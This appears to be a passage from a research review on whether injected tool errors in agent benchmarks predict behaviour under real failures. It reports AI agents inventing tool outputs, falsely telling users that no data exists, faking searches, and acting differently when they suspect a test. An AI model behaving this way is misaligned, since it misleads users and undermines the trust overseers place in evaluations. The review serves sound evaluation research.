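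The choice of framework may have mattered more. Agents built with LangChain lost 4.3 points to the errors, while agents with a planner that reissues its list of tools each round lost about 0.9 points more. But the planner agents received 8.6 errors per run, compared with 2.3 for the LangChain agents, so they may have done worse because they encountered more errors, not because they handled them badly. The researchers call this result suggestive.

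Iannillo and colleagues tried 28 servers but used only working ones in their experiment. Three servers didn't connect, so the experiment excluded these natural failures before the first run.

### Real permissions and canned messages

Realism also depends on what an agent can do after an error. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents restore the permissions of a blocked file, DeepSeek-V4 answered correctly in 59 of 72 runs (81.9 per cent), up from 7 of 72 (9.7 per cent) on the same 24 tasks.

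Many test environments store "files" as entries in a program's memory and return a fixed message when access should fail, so there are no permissions to restore. In these environments, DeepSeek-V4 would have looked almost as helpless as the smaller Llama model, which hardly benefited from being allowed to make repairs, even though the difference between the two agents was very large when repairs were possible.

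The 81.9 per cent figure may not hold in real offices, where a file may belong to another account and the agent then can't change its permissions. Kaynar and colleagues' environment is also partly artificial. It has a simulated web service and a restricted command line, and only three of its nine error types can come from real components. The others imitate the messages such components would return.

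Designers can check a simulated tool against the real one. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark with simulated office software, compares its services' responses with those recorded from real accounts. It describes small but systematic discrepancies. For example, a simulated service may return a complete record after a change where the real one returns only a few fields, or mark a field as empty where the real one leaves it out. The simulated Slack covers 45 of the 83 functions in the real interface. Researchers could use the same procedure to compare injected error messages with recorded ones.

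Even a simulation based on real events may get the frequency of problems wrong. *Memphis* (2026) tests agents that must get work done through simulated people in a city, and is based on one attempt with real workers. In the simulation, nearly every long trip was delayed, and workers were less likely than the real ones to get an item on the first try. Many of the agents' failures resembled those of the original agent, but the designers acknowledge that this was partly by design. They have no evidence that scores in the simulation predict performance with real workers.

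### What software testers found

Software testers have studied the same problem with artificial bugs. In *mutation testing*, a program makes small changes to working code, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and counts how many of the changed versions, called *mutants*, a set of tests catches. Testers want to know whether tests that catch mutants also catch real bugs.

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared mutants with 357 real bugs from five Java programs. Sets of tests that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real bugs, even after the researchers controlled for how much of the code the tests covered. For 73 per cent of the real bugs, a test that exposed the bug also caught mutants that the other tests had missed. This is direct evidence that catching mutants predicts catching real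 bugs, because the researchers ran the same tests on both.

In *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection*, Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues (2013) asked whether injected bugs resemble the ones that remain in software after testing. Up to 72 per cent of the injected bugs did not, because existing tests consistently caught them. An injected bug can therefore be a realistic programming mistake and still not represent the bugs that users encounter. The same may be true of simulated tool errors. Developers have probably removed most of the errors that produce obviously nonsensical output from real tools, so the remaining ones could be harder to notice than those a simple injector produces.

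The precedent shows that artificial faults can be useful predictors, but the result may not hold for agents. Just and colleagues had the corrected version of each program, so they knew exactly what had been wrong, whereas a tool's wrong answer rarely comes with the right one. Tests also usually give the same result when rerun, while an agent may accept a false number in one run and reject it in the next. An agent can also treat an error differently because it looks artificial, which a test can't do.

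### Broken tools in system cards

AI developers also run tests with broken tools and publish the results in *system cards*, their reports on a model's behaviour and safeguards. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI gave models questions that require a tool, such as a web browser, and either disabled the tool or made it return error codes. OpenAI measured how often the model deceived the user, for instance by inventing information the tool never supplied. The deception rate was 61 per cent for the older model o3 and 11 per cent for GPT-5's reasoning version.

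OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 on tasks of this type, rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The improvement may partly reflect practice with this kind of simulated failure. Disabled tools and error codes are also explicit errors, so the test provides little evidence about how the model handles truncated tables or false numbers.

The same card reports that, in conversations representative of real use, a monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged deception in about 4.8 per cent of o3's responses and 2.1 per cent of GPT-5's. o3's rate was 5.5 times GPT-5's in the broken-tool test and 2.3 times in the conversations. But the conversation figures cover every kind of deception, most of which may have nothing to do with tools. And with only two models, the two measures would give the same ranking half the time by chance.

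OpenAI has since made more use of recorded conversations. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates how often the model will deceive users by having it rewrite the last reply in recent conversations with GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.5 card uses the same method for disallowed content.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts from simulated deployments with what happened after release. The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four OpenAI models and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction correctly in 84 per cent of cases. In the categories that allowed a comparison with OpenAI's usual difficult test prompts, the method was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the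 prompts.

The forecasts were less accurate for actual rates. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model. The largest error involved a model using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted this in 1.7 of 100,000 replies, but it happened in 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. With a perfect copy of the environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

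They then tried to simulate tools more faithfully, using about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI employees. A language model wrote the tool's responses, with access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, past responses from the same tools, and read-only versions of online services. Another model then compared a real session with a simulated one and judged which was real. It chose the simulated session 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator lacked the extra material and 49.5 per cent of the time when the simulator had all of it, which is about the rate for guessing. The researchers had improved the simulator over several rounds against this judge, so a different judge might be better at spotting the simulation.

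The simulator has access to the original session, so it can also reproduce failures that really occurred, such as a brief loss of connection. An experiment could therefore present real failures at controlled times. Williams and colleagues don't report separately how agents responded to the reproduced failures.

### Tests that models recognise

An agent that can tell it is being tested may check a suspicious result more carefully than it would in ordinary work. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify finished sessions as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of conventional test sessions as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations, relying mostly on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. For tests that started from recorded conversations, the share labelled as tests was within a factor of 2.6 of the share for real conversations.

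A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about this during the task. In the same study, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of such tests, and the researchers detected no such reasoning in tests of ability. Most experiments with injected errors probably look more like tests of ability, but an odd result from a calculator could suggest to the model that it is being tested.

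The evidence that awareness changes behaviour is mixed. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded in 48 per cent of samples, and about being in an alignment test in 14 per cent. Within most test scenarios, showing awareness of an alignment test had no significant relationship with deception. An initial analysis had suggested that GPT-5 deceived less when it showed this awareness, but a better analysis showed that the result reflected differences between the scenarios.

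*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of robot control, found a relationship between suspecting a test and acting unsafely in three open-weight models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39 per cent of the others. The tasks themselves could explain this difference, since a blatantly dangerous instruction may both look like a test and be easier to refuse. In one episode, the model reasoned that the right response in a simulated test might be to refuse, but then carried out the unsafe instruction.

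Models may also suspect that the tools are simulated, rather than the test as a whole. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) put several models in simulated computer systems and read their reasoning. Most of the models considered, in a majority of their runs, whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. All except GPT-6 Astra stated more often that the services were real than that they were simulated. An agent that thinks a service is simulated might distrust its results or care less about the consequences of using them. These two reactions would bias an experiment in opposite directions.

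OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra lists evaluation awareness as one limit on what its alignment tests show about other situations. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses a design that helps to identify what makes a model recognise a test. The researchers ran ordinary tasks from the institute's internal use of a programming agent in their testing software. If a model still recognises a test, the software must be the cause, because the task is real. Researchers could apply the same idea to injected errors by comparing how often an agent suspects it is being tested when the error is present and when it is absent.

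### Failures that nobody injected

In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied commercial online services that mislead agents without an experimenter introducing errors. One example is a service that searches for people by job level and company size.

| Job level requested | Company size requested | People found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
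| vp | None | 160,884 |

All four calls returned a normal success code. The service uses a comma in the size range, so "51,200" means 51 to 200 employees. "vice_president" is not a term it supports, so searching for it returns zero results. If the size range has a hyphen, the service ignores the limit instead of rejecting the request, and returns people from companies of every size. An agent could easily notice the zero, but the 160,884 people returned without the size limit look like a valid result.

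To find out when this happens, Li and colleagues sent slightly altered requests to services from 27 vendors through Monid, a company that offers access to many services through one interface. When a service's machine-readable description listed the allowed values, all 111 faulty requests produced an error. When the description gave them only in a sentence for human readers, 44 of 61 failed silently. Monid's own software stopped 110 of the 111 requests before they reached the vendor, so the first result shows what a checking program can catch, not how well vendors handle such requests.

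Real error messages also differ in how much they help. All 113 rejections by Monid named the faulty part of the request and listed the allowed values, while all 14 rejections by vendors said only that the input was invalid. An injector that always returns a clear explanation would make recovery look easier than it was with these vendors.

Twelve models then used one of the services for ordinary tasks. Its description gave "executive" as an example of a department but didn't list the other 17 accepted terms. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a term that the service didn't accept. After the researchers added the list to the machine-readable description, the models did so in none of 89 attempts.

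Agents tried a different value before answering in only 11 of 94 longer runs that ended with an empty result, and none of these attempts succeeded. In 41 per cent of the runs, the agent wrongly told the user that no such people or companies existed, sometimes with a caveat, and in 12 per cent it invented a figure. In one run, an agent removed the department from its request and received 42.6 million unfiltered results.

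These numbers resemble the results with injected silent errors, which agents also seldom repaired. In a roughly comparable case, the payload test by Kaynar and colleagues, agents fabricated in 19.8 per cent of runs after an injected empty result. The natural failures seem to have misled agents more often, but Kaynar and colleagues' agents had another source for the answer, while Li and colleagues' agents could only try synonyms. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

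Li and colleagues argue that simulated tools can't show such failures, because a simulator follows the documentation and developers never document that a service will ignore part of a request. This is a good objection to simulators that a language model improvises from a description, but it doesn't apply to all simulated tools, since an experimenter who knows of the problem can program it. *AgentCheck* can already return the answer to a different question, and the wrong arguments in Gurram's experiment have a similar effect. However, an injector can't reveal a type of failure that its designer hasn't thought of.

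We also can't tell from the study how common these failures are, because the researchers looked for services with undisclosed terms and wrote tasks that avoided the vendor's vocabulary. With two further vendors, 355 tool calls produced no misleading empty results. With one of these services, models made a different error when asked for certified pre-owned cars. They searched for "used" cars in all 23 attempts, because the description mentioned only "used" and "new". The researchers disclose their affiliation with Monid, but they support their figures on documentation with 2,501 public descriptions from elsewhere, 40.1 per cent of which stated at least one restriction only in prose.

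Explicit errors in ordinary runs look much less harmful than MCP-Injector's results might suggest. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), agents recovered after 89.8 per cent of the tool errors that the researchers labelled in a general sample. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that programming agents had recovered from at least one error in 71 per cent of their successful runs. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 met errors from a business service about as often in tasks it completed as in tasks it failed.

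Many of these errors were probably the agents' own mistakes, such as malformed requests, which they could correct and resend. MCP-Injector's errors were almost all permanent and affected every tool. The results therefore don't contradict each other, but their difference shows why a 60 per cent loss under a stress profile shouldn't be used to estimate what happens on a normal day. The figures for natural errors can be too low, because researchers can easily miss silent errors when they label a run.

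A few benchmarks include failures that researchers did not choose individually. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) mentions MCP-Atlas, which uses working MCP servers with real request limits, and Gaia2, which injects failures at random with a set probability for each tool. MCP-Atlas comes closer to natural failure, but one agent may encounter an overloaded server when another does not.

### A direct test of prediction

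A search found no study that correlates the same agents' behaviour under injected and natural failures.

1. Researchers record the tool calls of several agents in real, read-only tasks over some months. They check a random sample of results against a second source, to find silent errors as well as explicit ones.
2. For each natural failure, they save the agent's history and the state of its tools. They then construct an injected error of the same type and persistence without copying the real response.
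3. Every agent continues from each saved state several times, with the real failure, with the injected error and with the correct result.
4. The researchers predict each agent's behaviour under real failures from its behaviour under injected ones, and publish the predictions before they look at the outcomes.

Starting from saved states is necessary because natural failures are rare. If one call in 100 fails and a task takes five calls, about 4.9 per cent of tasks contain a failure, so researchers have to run around 4,100 tasks to collect 200 that do. With saved states, they run those tasks once instead of once for every agent. But a replayed failure isn't entirely natural, so they should also follow some agents live to see whether replay changes the result.

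The third step includes a correct result because more capable agents solve more tasks with both injected and real errors. Their scores in the two conditions would therefore correlate even if an agent's handling of injected errors didn't predict its handling of real ones. To avoid this, the researchers should correlate how far each agent's score falls in each condition relative to its runs with correct results.

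They would also need many agents. With an observed correlation of 0.8, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.94 for 12 agents and from about 0.62 to 0.90 for 30. The agents should come from different developers, because 30 versions of one model would provide much less information than 30 separately developed agents.

A high correlation would justify using injected errors to choose between agents, but not to estimate how often an agent will mislead its users. If every agent adopted 60 per cent of the injected errors and 20 per cent of the matching natural ones, the laboratory figure would be three times too high. Researchers could correct for that factor, but they would have to measure it again for other tools and later models.
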